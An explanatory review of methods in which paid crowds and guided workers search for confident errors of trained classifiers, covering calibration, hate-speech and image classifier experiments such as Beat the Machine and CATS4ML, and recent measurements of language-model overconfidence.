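# Human-guided search for high-confidence errors of trained classifiers

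## What is a confident error, and why does the model need outside help to find it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers train it on examples with known classes, and it then labels new inputs. Most classifiers also return a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the label is right. Some wrong labels come with a score close to 1, and a user who trusts the score has no reason to check them. Human-guided search is a group of methods in which people help find these confident errors by checking predictions, bringing in new inputs or writing tests. Research on it began around 2011 with experiments on paid crowds, and algorithms for choosing what people should check followed from 2016.

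### Scores, thresholds and the people who check

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, and reports experiments on a hate-speech classifier. The classifier reads a page and returns "hateful" or "benign" with a confidence score. If the firm sets a threshold of 0.9, it accepts any label that scores at least 0.9 and has a person read the remaining pages. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes a similar rule for deployed image classifiers: the system accepts a prediction on an input x if the score s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. The system therefore accepts any error that scores at least τ without human review.

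Whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, of 1,000 pages with a score of 0.9, about 900 have the right label. Overconfidence is the amount by which a classifier's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy. The image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) is an ordinary case, with a mean score of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% over 1,000 images, so it was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points.

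To learn whether a label is right, the firm needs an oracle, a person or system that supplies the true label on request. Here the oracle is a trained reviewer. Her time costs money, so the firm has a query budget, the number of labels it can pay for. If the pages she reads come from a fixed collection of unlabelled pages, that collection is called the pool. Labelling a benign page hateful loses a little advertising space, but the firm is much more afraid of labelling a hateful page benign, which puts a client's brand next to abuse. "Benign" is therefore the critical class, the class that does the most harm when wrongly predicted.

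A confident error is a wrong prediction whose score lies above the threshold τ. If M(x) is the class that the classifier predicts, y(x) is the true class and c(x) is the score, the confident errors are the inputs for which M(x) ≠ y(x) and c(x) > τ. An error with c(x) ≤ τ is a known unknown, because the low score indicates that the prediction may be wrong. Much of the literature calls confident errors "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld that Attenberg and colleagues quote at the start of their paper.

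Whoever runs the search chooses the confidence threshold τ, so error counts from different studies are hard to compare. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) set it at 0.65 in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with a score of 0.65, so some errors above such a threshold are expected even when the scores are accurate.

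### The white dog

Lakkaraju and colleagues explain how a confident error arises using the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. The training photographs happen to show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. The classifier could use features such as nose shape and whiskers, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these photographs. Training can therefore produce the rule "black means dog, anything else means cat", which makes no mistakes on the training set. When the classifier is later shown a white dog, the rule gives a clear answer, so it returns "cat" with a high score.

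The score in this case measures how clearly the learned rule applies to the input. No training photograph contradicted the rule, so nothing in the training data could have lowered the score. The classifier will make the same error on every white or brown dog. A blind spot is a group of similar inputs on which the classifier is systematically and confidently wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues created this blind spot deliberately, using 25,000 photographs and a training set of black dogs and non-black cats.

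Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, name three causes of such failures:

- **Biased training data.** The white dog belongs here, and so does a kind of hate speech that the developers never thought to collect. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both of which they had come across on real pages.
- **A shift between training and use.** Lakkaraju and colleagues created one by training a classifier of positive and negative opinions on reviews of electronics and then running it on reviews of books.
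- **A classifier too simple for the task.** A program that only counts words has to give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label with the same score, whatever data it trains on.

### Do current models still make confident errors?

Trained classifiers do make confident errors, though how often depends heavily on the model. Wang and Song (2026) ran the closest test to the advertising firm's problem in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026 they gave four large language models 3,728 short test cases and asked for a label (hate speech or not), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason for each case. All four did well, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) between 0.953 and 0.966. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reported a confidence of 0.9 or more on 84% of its errors. A firm that used this model and sent every answer below 0.9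 to a reviewer would catch 16% of the mistakes.

Some of the other models did better. Wang and Song measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. MiniMax reached 0.778, DeepSeek Flash 0.904 and GLM-5.3-Flash 0.925. Some of the errors are also open to dispute. All four models contradicted the official label on 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, which the models classified as hate speech but the test's definition excludes.

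Models from other developers differ as much. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares stated probabilities with actual accuracy on four-option questions. The two are close for Claude Opus 4.6, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probability has little to do with whether its answer is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a small chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a mean confidence of about 98 out of 100, but the GPT model was right 97.1% of the time and the Gemini model 84.3%. The quiz has only 34 underlying questions and its single author works at a company, so the exact gap deserves little weight. An example at the better end comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could name the writer of a text from the text alone. When Claude Fable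 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right writer 87% of the time.

A language model can be confidently wrong even when it has learned the relevant fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues kept only the questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then asked the same questions in a new setting, such as after an opening in which a child asks for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. They measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability that the model assigns to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. In *HACK* (2025), a later study of the same kind, the range was 9% to 43%.

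These errors were also too consistent to be just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared which questions produced confident errors in two different settings. For a Llama model on one set of trivia questions, the overlap was 27%, against less than 4% for random draws from all the wrong answers. Training a model to follow instructions made its errors more confident. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's had 0.9 or more. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, and the researchers picked settings that tend to produce errors, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems. They do show that a model can give a confident wrong answer even when the right one is available somewhere in it.

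Good average calibration doesn't rule out confident errors either. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy of the models ranked (0.127, against 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B), but it missed the largest share of harmful items. Its scores were reasonable on harmless text and poor on harmful text, which is what an advertiser mainly cares about, and the average didn't show this difference.

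### Why low scores are the wrong place to look

Active learning is a standard way to use a small labelling budget, and its most common form is uncertainty sampling. Developers sort the pool by confidence, lowest first, send the inputs at the top of the list to the oracle, add the new labels to the training data and train the model again. The white dog, with a score of, say, 0.97, is near the bottom of the list. The budget runs out long before anyone reaches it, so the training data doesn't include a correction and the next version of the model keeps the rule about colour.

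A deployed system that refers only doubtful cases to a person also leaves confident errors unchecked. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a system for photographs in which a person checks a possible cat only when the model's confidence is low. More reviewers would not help, since none of them would receive the high-confidence cases.

Uncertainty sampling is still a reasonable way to improve a classifier, because inputs near the boundary between two classes are often the most useful for that purpose. Attenberg and colleagues point out that checking only low-confidence predictions would also turn up the largest number of errors. But these would all be known unknowns, and the search would miss the high-confidence errors, which the firm has no other way of noticing.

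Some businesses learn of these errors without searching for them. When a cardholder finds a fraudulent charge and calls the bank, the bank learns that its fraud classifier missed it. But people don't reliably report a hateful page that a classifier labeled benign, so a firm can run that classifier for years without learning of the error.

Shin and Kim looked for warning signs inside the classifier other than its score. An image classifier first turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and then reduces that list to one score, which loses much of the information. In one common model with 768 such numbers, the representation can shift slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on the score. Shin and Kim measured how typical each representation is of the predicted class and combined this with the score. The combination ranked errors at least as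 well as the score alone in 382 of 385 test conditions. The gains can be small: in two versions of the same model they were 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, with larger gains on unusual real-world pictures. In the *ShiftGuard* experiment, adding a broadly similar distance measure made error detection slightly worse. Internal signals may improve the order in which people check predictions, but the firm still has to ask someone for the true label.

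### Why random checks find so little

The firm could ignore the scores and have its reviewer read pages at random. Attenberg and colleagues work out what this would cost. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages are hateful and that the classifier is 95% accurate on each class. (The paper prints "95% error rate", which must be a slip, because its figures only come out with 95% accuracy.) In a random sample of 20,000 pages one would expect the following:

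| | Labelled hateful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The reviewer reads 20,000 pages and finds one hateful page that the classifier missed, along with about 1,000 false alarms. If she skips the pages labelled hateful, she avoids the false alarms but still has to search 18,982 pages for the missed one. The real workload is probably larger. Attenberg and colleagues put the share of hateful pages at far less than 0.1%, and note that reliable labels often take more than one reader per page. The missed page might also have had a low score, in which case it was a known unknown and the firm could have found it with less work.

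Errors this rare still matter, because under the same assumptions the classifier would label 50,000 hateful pages as benign in a collection of a billion.

### Picking from a pool, or bringing in something new

Something other than low confidence therefore has to guide the labelling. One option is to search a pool of inputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues take all the inputs that the classifier has assigned to the critical class with a score above the threshold, and an algorithm uses the oracle's answers so far to choose which one it should label next. The human's job is easy, and if the pool is a fair sample of real traffic, so are the inputs under examination. But the approach assumes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state openly, that confident errors cluster together and that the available features are good enough to tell the clusters apart. If either assumption fails, the algorithm has little information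 to guide its choices, and without usable features it can do no better than blind search. It also can't find a blind spot that has no examples in the pool.

People can also choose from a pool by hand. In the CATS4ML challenge, which Aroyo and Paritosh helped to run, participants searched an existing public collection of photographs for ones that models would get wrong. They scored when human raters disagreed with the average verdict of several models. The organisers wanted ordinary, unaltered pictures because these are better evidence of everyday failures than images doctored to fool a machine.

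The other option is to invent or fetch inputs that no pool contains. Attenberg and colleagues asked workers to search the web for pages that the classifier would get wrong and submit their addresses. The more confident the wrong prediction was, the more the workers were paid. The firm can learn little from these pages about how common an error is in its own traffic, because the workers searched for errors deliberately. But this method gets around the arithmetic above, since someone who knows of a forum where people post abuse about dwarves can go straight there without reading 20,000 pages first.

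## How well do people find confident errors when they are paid for each one?

Attenberg and colleagues built a system called Beat the Machine, which pays workers to find web pages that a classifier will label wrongly. The workers had no special training and came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When they searched for mistakes by a hate-speech classifier, 27% of the pages they submitted were ones it had mislabeled. The classifier was 100% confident in about a quarter of these wrong labels. The researchers went through four versions of the task before they got this result.

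### Four versions of the task

In the first version, a worker submitted web addresses that she expected the classifier to get wrong. She earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier did get wrong. Trusted reviewers, whom the researchers had recruited and trained separately, read each page and supplied the true label, which took between a few minutes and a few hours. Until then, the worker couldn't tell whether her idea about the classifier's weaknesses was any good, so she didn't know whether to keep pursuing it or try another.

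The researchers then had the classifier label each page as soon as a worker entered its address. A worker who disagreed with the label could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once a reviewer agreed with her. This removed most of the waiting, but the advertising firm was now paying for harmless pages that the classifier called hateful, when it wanted hateful pages that the classifier called benign. These false alarms are much easier to find. With the rates assumed earlier, there are 999 of them for every hateful page that the classifier misses, and a worker can find them by looking through the pages it has flagged. Workers also cheated a good deal, some by submitting random addresses and disputing every label even though the classifier was right.

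For the third version, the researchers split the work into two tasks. One asked only for hateful pages labelled benign, and the other only for benign pages labelled hateful. This simplified the instructions and made some of the cheating pointless. Before the split, a worker could submit a page that the classifier clearly labelled hateful, call it harmless, and hope that the reviewer would agree. The first task accepted only pages labelled benign, so the system could reject such a page without a reviewer.

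The last change made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. An error at close to 100% confidence earned 1,000 points, worth 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. A flat bonus pays the same for an error at 55% confidence as for one at 100%, although the firm could have found the 55% error by itself. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave a 60% chance of being hateful.

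Attenberg and colleagues don't report running the four versions side by side, so it's unclear how much of the final result came from the new bonus and how much from the instant feedback or the split. Their account of what went wrong is still convincing as a description of how people respond to incentives.

### What the workers found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final version with a standard quality check, a sample stratified by confidence. They divided the range of scores from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, drew the same number of pages at random from each bin, and had student interns inspect them. Firms use this kind of sample because it includes many more pages the classifier is unsure about than a plain random sample, and so finds more errors. The researchers ran the comparison on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

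| Classifier | Errors among pages that workers submitted | Errors in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

For hate speech, a reviewer therefore had to read about 4 submitted pages to confirm one error, compared with 11 pages from the sample. A hundred submissions would contain 27 errors and cost at most $13.70 in bonuses, or about 51 cents per error, not counting the reviewers' wages.

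The size of this lead depends on how the researchers drew the sample, since more pages from the low-confidence bins would have raised its share of errors. Severity is therefore the more useful comparison, and the workers found clearly more severe errors. A quarter of the errors they found were pages that the classifier had called benign with 100% confidence, while most errors in the stratified sample were close to the boundary between the two classes. If the same fraction holds for the hate-speech task, about one submission in 15 was a hateful page that the classifier had called benign with 100% confidence. Under the earlier assumptions, a random search would need nearly 19,000 pages to find one missed page at any level of confidence.

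The 27% is the share of disputed pages on which the reviewers agreed with the worker. It leaves out pages that workers looked at but didn't submit after seeing the classifier's label, which makes the workers look more successful. Even so, 27% is fairly low. Part of the reason may be that the system also paid for submissions that weren't errors, through the 1 cent per five addresses and the bonus for hesitant labels. Workers and reviewers may also have disagreed about what counts as hateful. The workshop paper gives neither the number of workers nor the number of pages behind these percentages, so it's hard to judge how much the percentages would change if someone repeated the experiment.

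### Hit rate and error rate

Both columns of the table show hit rates, meaning the share of checked pages that are errors. This can be very different from the error rate, which is the share of pages in the firm's traffic that the classifier gets wrong. People running a search pick pages that are likely to be errors.

The hit rate of a stratified sample can be turned into an error rate. Suppose the firm checks 1,000 pages in five bins and gets the results below. The numbers are invented. The score is the classifier's probability that the page is hateful, so a score near 0 means a confident "benign".

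| Score | Share of traffic | Pages checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 97% | 200 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1% | 200 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5% | 200 | 40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5% | 200 | 30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1% | 200 | 8 |

The hit rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. To estimate the error rate, the firm weights each bin by its share of traffic. If w is a bin's share of traffic and e is the share of errors among the pages checked in it, the estimate is the sum of w × e over all the bins:

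0.97 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.06 + 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.005 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.00275

So a hit rate of 9% corresponds to an estimated error rate of about 0.3%. The calculation works because the firm drew the pages itself and knows how likely each page was to be sampled.

Nobody knows how likely workers are to fetch any given page. One may go to a forum she remembers, and another may type insults into a search engine. Their hit rate could be 27% whether the blind spot they found covers one page in a thousand or one in a hundred million, as long as they can find enough examples to submit. Similarly, if the hit rate fell from 27% to 10% after an update, the classifier might have improved, or the workers might have run out of ideas.

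The stratified sample also has a weakness, which shows in the top row of the table. The 200 checks in that bin found no hateful pages, though the bin holds nearly all the traffic and all the hateful pages that the classifier confidently calls benign. If one page in 1,000 in that bin were hateful, 200 checks would still find none 82% of the time, and the firm would be missing 970 hateful pages in every million pages of traffic. Some sampling methods distribute checks more efficiently across the range of scores, but Attenberg and colleagues warn that with a capable classifier it may take millions of samples from its confident predictions to reveal one error. A firm has to sample its own traffic to learn how often its classifier fails, but it will probably get examples of the worst failures sooner from paid workers.

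### Do the errors form patterns?

A list of confident errors is more useful if the errors have something in common. Developers can collect more pages of a kind they had overlooked, but they can do little about a hundred unrelated errors. To check whether the errors were related, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones, using only the errors that workers had found, both missed pages and false alarms. They tested it by cross-validation, which means training on part of the collection, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held out. If the errors had nothing in common, training on some of them would not help the model classify the others.

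The new model did well. The researchers also trained and tested a model on the pages from the stratified sample. It did less well, which they attributed to those pages being ambiguous. When they tested each model on the other's pages, little of what it had learned carried over. They concluded that the workers had found whole areas, unexplored by sampling, in which the classifier fails systematically.

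The first part of this argument has a problem. The old classifier got every page in the workers' collection wrong, so each page's true label is the opposite of the old one. A new model could therefore score well by learning the old classifier's rule and reversing it, even if the errors had nothing else in common. Reversing the rule would work best on confident errors, which lie far from the old boundary, and worst on near misses, so it would also explain why the model did less well on the sampled pages. The poor carry-over is some evidence against this explanation, because a reversed rule should have helped somewhat with other errors by the same classifier.

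The workers may also have produced part of the pattern themselves, since someone who discovers that one kind of page earns 50 cents has an incentive to submit more like it. The resulting errors would be real and related, but a hundred of them might reveal only one blind spot. Attenberg and colleagues did not count how many separate weaknesses the workers found. They also did not add the errors to the old classifier's training data, and they called the question of how to use them to improve a model "very complicated".

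In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about a later paper on the same work, Ipeirotis explained why untrained people could find these areas. A classifier works as if its data were the whole world, while people can think of cases that the data lacks. He was by then applying the idea to a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. Independent financial analysts who knew the field well had to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught. The Mechanical Turk workers had much less to go on, mainly their own ideas and the classifier's label for each page they tried. A later method, in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, gives workers a rule that approximates how the classifier makes its confident predictions.

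### Google's CATS4ML challenge

CATS4ML, short for Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning, was an open competition for points that ran until the end of April 2021. Participants searched photographs from Open Images, a collection with about 9 million pictures and 20,000 possible labels. A machine assigned most of the labels, and people have verified only a small part of them.

Aroyo and Paritosh announced 24 target labels, although the later analysis lists 23, among them "bird", "canoe", "muffin", "nurse" and "funeral". Participants submitted image-label pairs. A picture of a bat with the label "bird" would score if the models labeled it a bird and human raters didn't. The same picture could score again under another label if the models failed to detect something that people could see in it. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts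 from bagels* (2021) divides the expected errors into "rare" and "tricky" ones, though some pictures are both. A rare error might involve an obscure breed of dog. In a tricky one, an odd angle or framing misleads the model, but the context makes the answer clear to a person.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the results. Only ten people took part, but they submitted more than 14,000 pairs, which human raters and six Google image classifiers judged. The table shows how many pairs remained at each step.

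| | Pairs | Share of unique pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions | 13,683 | |
| Unique pairs | 10,668 | 100% |
| Pairs with a clear human answer | 6,564 | 62% |
| At least one model wrong | 4,780 | 45% |
| At least four models wrong | 1,569 | 15% |
| All six models wrong | 710 | 7% |

The largest loss of submissions came from disagreement among the human raters. Nineteen raters in the United States, India and Canada judged each pair, and another 14 later judged most of the pairs. Parrish and colleagues counted an answer as clear if at least 66% of the raters agreed on yes or on no. The raters fell short of that on 4,104 pairs, often understandably, since people can disagree about whether a roast chicken or a painting of a bird is a bird. More than a third of the unique submissions therefore failed the organisers' requirement that people can interpret the pictures reliably, regardless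 of how the models answered.

The hit rate is therefore 45%, 15% or 7%, depending on how many models have to be wrong. None of these rates is fairly comparable with the 27% from Beat the Machine, where participants had one classifier to beat and earned money for each error. Getting at least one of the six models wrong is also fairly easy, since some of them were used to build Open Images, and participants could inspect that dataset's machine labels. The 710 pairs that all six got wrong are weaker evidence than they look, because the six were variants of a single design and probably share many of its faults. Parrish and colleagues report how many models were wrong but not how confident they were, so some of these errors may be known unknowns.

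Their analysis of the causes is more informative. Raters chose one or more reasons for each error from a fixed list. For the 710 pairs that every model got wrong, the most common reason was that the picture looked like what the label named, as a bat looks like a bird (55%). The next most common were unusual depictions (33%) and misleading backgrounds (30%). A model that relies on the background makes the same kind of mistake as the classifier that told cats from dogs by their colour. Across all the errors that raters examined, unusual depictions were the most common reason, at 38%, compared with 23% for visual similarity.

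The submissions also show that a search depends heavily on what the searchers like to look for. Birds made up 26% of the unique pairs (2,781), while "nurse" had only 45. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the collection has many pictures of birds, that they are easy to browse, and that participants knew the many ways a bird can appear. The higher count is therefore not evidence that the models were worse at birds. The kind of error also varied. Raters clearly saw no chopsticks in 702 of the 877 "chopsticks" pairs, but only 43 of the bird pairs clearly had no bird.

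*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) presented a test set, based on the submissions, for evaluating other models. Such a set can show whether a new model handles these pictures better than an old one. It can't show how often either fails on ordinary photographs, for the same reason that the workers' hit rate couldn't.

Beat the Machine tested classifiers from 2011 or earlier, and CATS4ML tested image models from 2015 to 2022. Neither tested a large language model, so their hit rates are a poor guide to how often paid workers would beat the moderation systems of 2026.

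Researchers still hold open contests against classifiers, but a contest can also reward errors that entrants create by altering inputs. Colliding with Adversaries, a 2025 competition in particle physics, gave entrants a trained classifier and a set of inputs. In one task, they had to make the classifier fail as often as possible while changing each input as little as possible. In the other, they had to build a classifier that withstands such changes and still does well on unaltered data. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning entry for the second task. Neither task required entrants to find unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong, as the Mechanical Turk workers and the CATS4ML participants had to do.

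## What changes when people are told where to look?

The workers in Beat the Machine had to guess where the classifier was weak, and reviewers rejected almost three quarters of the errors they claimed. Several later methods also rely on people for inputs or ideas but give them a lead, such as a summary of how the classifier makes its confident predictions or a set of known errors. In experiments, these leads have often helped people find more errors for the same effort. It is much less clear whether they also help people find more kinds of error.

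### Contradicting a rule

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) first separate the texts that the classifier confidently assigns to the critical class from all the others. They then adapt a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to find short rules that reproduce this division. The rules use only human-readable features, such as whether a word is present, and no text falls under more than one rule. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* presents the method at full length.

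For the advertising firm, whose critical class is "benign", one rule might look like this (the rule and the sentences that follow are invented):

"football" is present AND "kill" is absent → benign, with high confidence

A worker sees the rule together with a text that fits it and that the classifier has confidently labelled benign, for example "The football club opens its new stand on Saturday". She then does one of the following:

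- If the text is in fact hateful, she reports it, and the search has found a confident error.
- If it is harmless, she rewrites it so that it becomes hateful but still fits the rule. She might write "Dwarves are vermin and the football club should ban them from its new stand".
- If she can't think of a suitable rewrite, she rejects the text.

The classifier labels the rewritten text. If it again returns "benign" above the threshold, she has produced a confident error. If the word "vermin" changes the label, her attempt fails because the rule left out something that affects the classifier's output.

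Vandenhof and Law value each confident error at 1 and subtract a fixed cost for whatever the worker did. A bandit algorithm, which favours rules that have paid off but keeps trying others, picks the next rule. It needs three estimates for each rule: the chance q that a text under the rule is already an error, the chance r that the worker rejects a text that isn't, and the chance m that the classifier confidently mislabels a rewritten text. If reporting, rewriting and rejecting cost a, b and d, the expected value of showing the rule once is

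q(1 − a) + (1 − q)[(1 − r)(m − b) − rd]

Suppose q = 0.05, r = 0.1, a = d = 0.1 and b = 0.3. A rule with m = 0.6 is then worth about 0.29 each time a worker sees it. If the rule imitates the classifier badly and m is only 0.2, the value falls to −0.05, so the firm loses money by showing it.

Vandenhof and Law ran the method on Mechanical Turk with three collections of text. The classifiers were simple models based on which words occur, not their order. To ensure there were enough errors to find, they removed a cluster of similar texts from the training data. They mainly compared the method with the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses only existing texts. They also tested one version without the rule and another that chose rules at random instead of with the bandit.

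| Texts | Gain in total value over Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm | Did showing a rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | 67.5% | No clear benefit |
| 500,000 food reviews | 32.1% | Yes, a great deal |
| 5,000 text messages (spam or not) | 68.5% | Yes, a great deal |

The film reviews are the odd case. The rules for them had a precision of 60.7%, so the classifier did not confidently place about four in ten of the matching reviews in the critical class. Showing workers these rules brought no clear benefit, yet the method still beat the algorithm by 67.5%. Most of that gain must therefore have come from letting people write new texts, and some of the gain on the other two collections probably did too. A search through existing texts eventually runs out of errors, while workers can keep writing new ones. The scoring counts a rewritten review the same as a real one, although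 a rewritten review is no evidence that anybody would post it.

The bandit contributed little, since choosing rules at random gave about the same total value.

### Building on errors already found

Errors that people have already found can also guide the search. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) added a second stage to Beat the Machine. As *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) explains, people first find some confident errors and label what they have in common. These labels are used to train an "expansion classifier", which searches an unlabelled collection for more examples. If workers had found a few pages of abuse about dwarves, the firm could use an expansion classifier to pull similar pages out of millions and send only those to its reviewer.

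This saves a lot of searching, but somebody still has to find the first errors, and the expansion classifier has to recognise the pattern. Liu and colleagues note that this is often hard. The expansion classifier might miss a pattern such as "abuse phrased as a compliment" for the same reason that the original classifier did.

Cabrera and colleagues avoid the second classifier by leaving the patterns in words. They collect failure reports, which are sentences from users about how or why a system went wrong. The idea comes from bug reports in ordinary software, but a single failure report is much less useful than a bug report. A classifier produces no error log that points to the faulty part, and any one mistake may be a fluke, so developers need many reports of the same problem before they can act on it. The researchers also tried asking for short tags but found that these lost too much detail.

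To test the idea, the researchers trained a model to detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. It was over 99% accurate, and workers on Mechanical Turk described its mistakes. A program called Deblinder arranges these reports on a map by the similarity of their wording. A developer who notices a group of reports about, say, people photographed outdoors can form a hypothesis and test it by finding similar photographs or altering one to see whether the label changes. Ten practitioners tried the program and found consistent failures, with evidence to support them. The researchers retrained a model on extra data from the groups these practitioners had identified, and it performed better. The ten-person trial shows that developers can use the tool, but it gives little evidence of how many failures they overlooked.

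Failure reports also depend on users who understand the input and can see the output. A traveller at a passport kiosk knows whether he is wearing glasses, but readers of a hateful page don't see the classifier's label unless the firm shows it to them. Cabrera and colleagues look for groups of inputs with more errors than average, whatever the classifier's confidence, so some of the failures would be known unknowns.

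Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, object to methods that make workers produce their own examples. Writing a sentence is easy, but few people can make a photograph to order, and searching the web for one is slow. In their design, people only describe existing photographs. The classifier had learned only birds, zebras and trains, so it was bound to mislabel the aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks that also appeared in the test photographs. It labelled one aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

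For each photograph the classifier labels confidently, the method ranks the other test photographs by similarity to it, once using the classifier's features and once using the nouns in people's descriptions. An aeroplane might be close to birds by features but close to other aeroplanes by nouns. A large difference between the rankings suggests the label may be wrong. The researchers add the 100 most suspect photographs to the training data, with labels taken from the descriptions, and retrain the classifier. The next round uses a fresh set of test photographs.

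Accuracy rose from 46% in the first round to 82% in the tenth. The evidence about the search itself is weaker. In the first round, 55 of the 100 photographs that the method picked showed one of the missing subjects, but so did 51% of the whole test set, so a random draw would have done nearly as well. The fairer comparison is with confidently labelled photographs, where the proportion may have been lower. Han and colleagues also report finding more errors than the algorithms of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld. However, errors are easy to find in a classifier that has never seen half of the subjects, and the crowd was simulated using captions that people had written for an earlier project.

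### Asking what the model should know

People can also help without having seen any errors, because they know what makes a thing recognisable. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, studied classifiers that name the type of room in a photograph. Some workers saw a photograph with a list of objects a program had detected in it. They corrected the list, rated how relevant each object was, and chose the smallest set that would identify the room. For a kitchen, this might be the oven, sink and counter. Other workers saw the photograph overlaid with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the classifier, and named the objects in the highlighted areas.

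Comparing the two answers gives a readable diagnosis. In one case, a classifier labelled a kitchen "conference room". Its heat map highlighted a chair and the ceiling but not the microwave, oven, counter or sink. An algorithm chose 300 photographs from each of two collections to represent groups of similar photographs, and the workers examined them. The system then flagged other photographs in those groups as likely errors of the same kind if the classifier had labelled them confidently.

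Sharifi Noorian and colleagues measured precision (the share of flagged photographs that were errors) and recall (the share of errors that were flagged). On F1, a score that combines the two, they report an average improvement of 31% over the algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues across eight tests, with a range of 3% to 64%. In the test with the largest improvement, their method flagged 72% of the errors, and 87% of the photographs it flagged were errors, compared with 39% and 62% for the algorithm.

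Together, the two human tasks raised precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version with no human task. The "should know" question in the paper's title accounts for only a small part of the gain in precision. Adding its answers to the heat-map answers raised precision and recall by 5% each, and the benefit to precision was clearest when the budget was small.

### What guidance costs

A worker who must follow a rule about football can't submit her best idea if it isn't about football. An expansion classifier trained on abuse about dwarves will retrieve more abuse about dwarves, but not abuse about data miners. Guidance can therefore raise the number of errors found while reducing their variety. To measure this, a researcher would give guided and unguided people the same budget and count the separate blind spots each group found. Vandenhof and Law had workers with and without rules, but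 the total value they report doesn't separate new blind spots from repeats of an old one. Their result for film reviews shows that a poor rule can fail to help, but not which errors the rule kept workers from finding.

Han and colleagues' experiment gives some direct evidence of narrowing. Their method picked aeroplanes much more often than giraffes or clocks, because the classifier's features for aeroplanes differed most from people's descriptions. For the first 500 or so photographs picked, the classifier improved more with Bansal and Weld's method, which is designed to spread its choices.

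Sharifi Noorian and colleagues come closest to measuring what a guided search misses, because they planted the classifier's weaknesses themselves. For example, they removed beds from the training photographs of every room except bedrooms, so that the classifier would treat any room with a bed as a bedroom. They also removed sofas from the training photographs of living rooms, so that it would not associate sofas with living rooms. The table gives results for four of the nine planted weaknesses, with one classifier and one collection of photographs.

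| Planted weakness | Confident errors it caused | Share found and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms with a sofa | 76 | 55% |
| Other rooms with a bed, labelled "bedroom" | 545 | 37% |
| Conference rooms with a woman at a table | 207 | 5% |
| Other rooms with a chair, labelled "conference room" | 13 | 0% |

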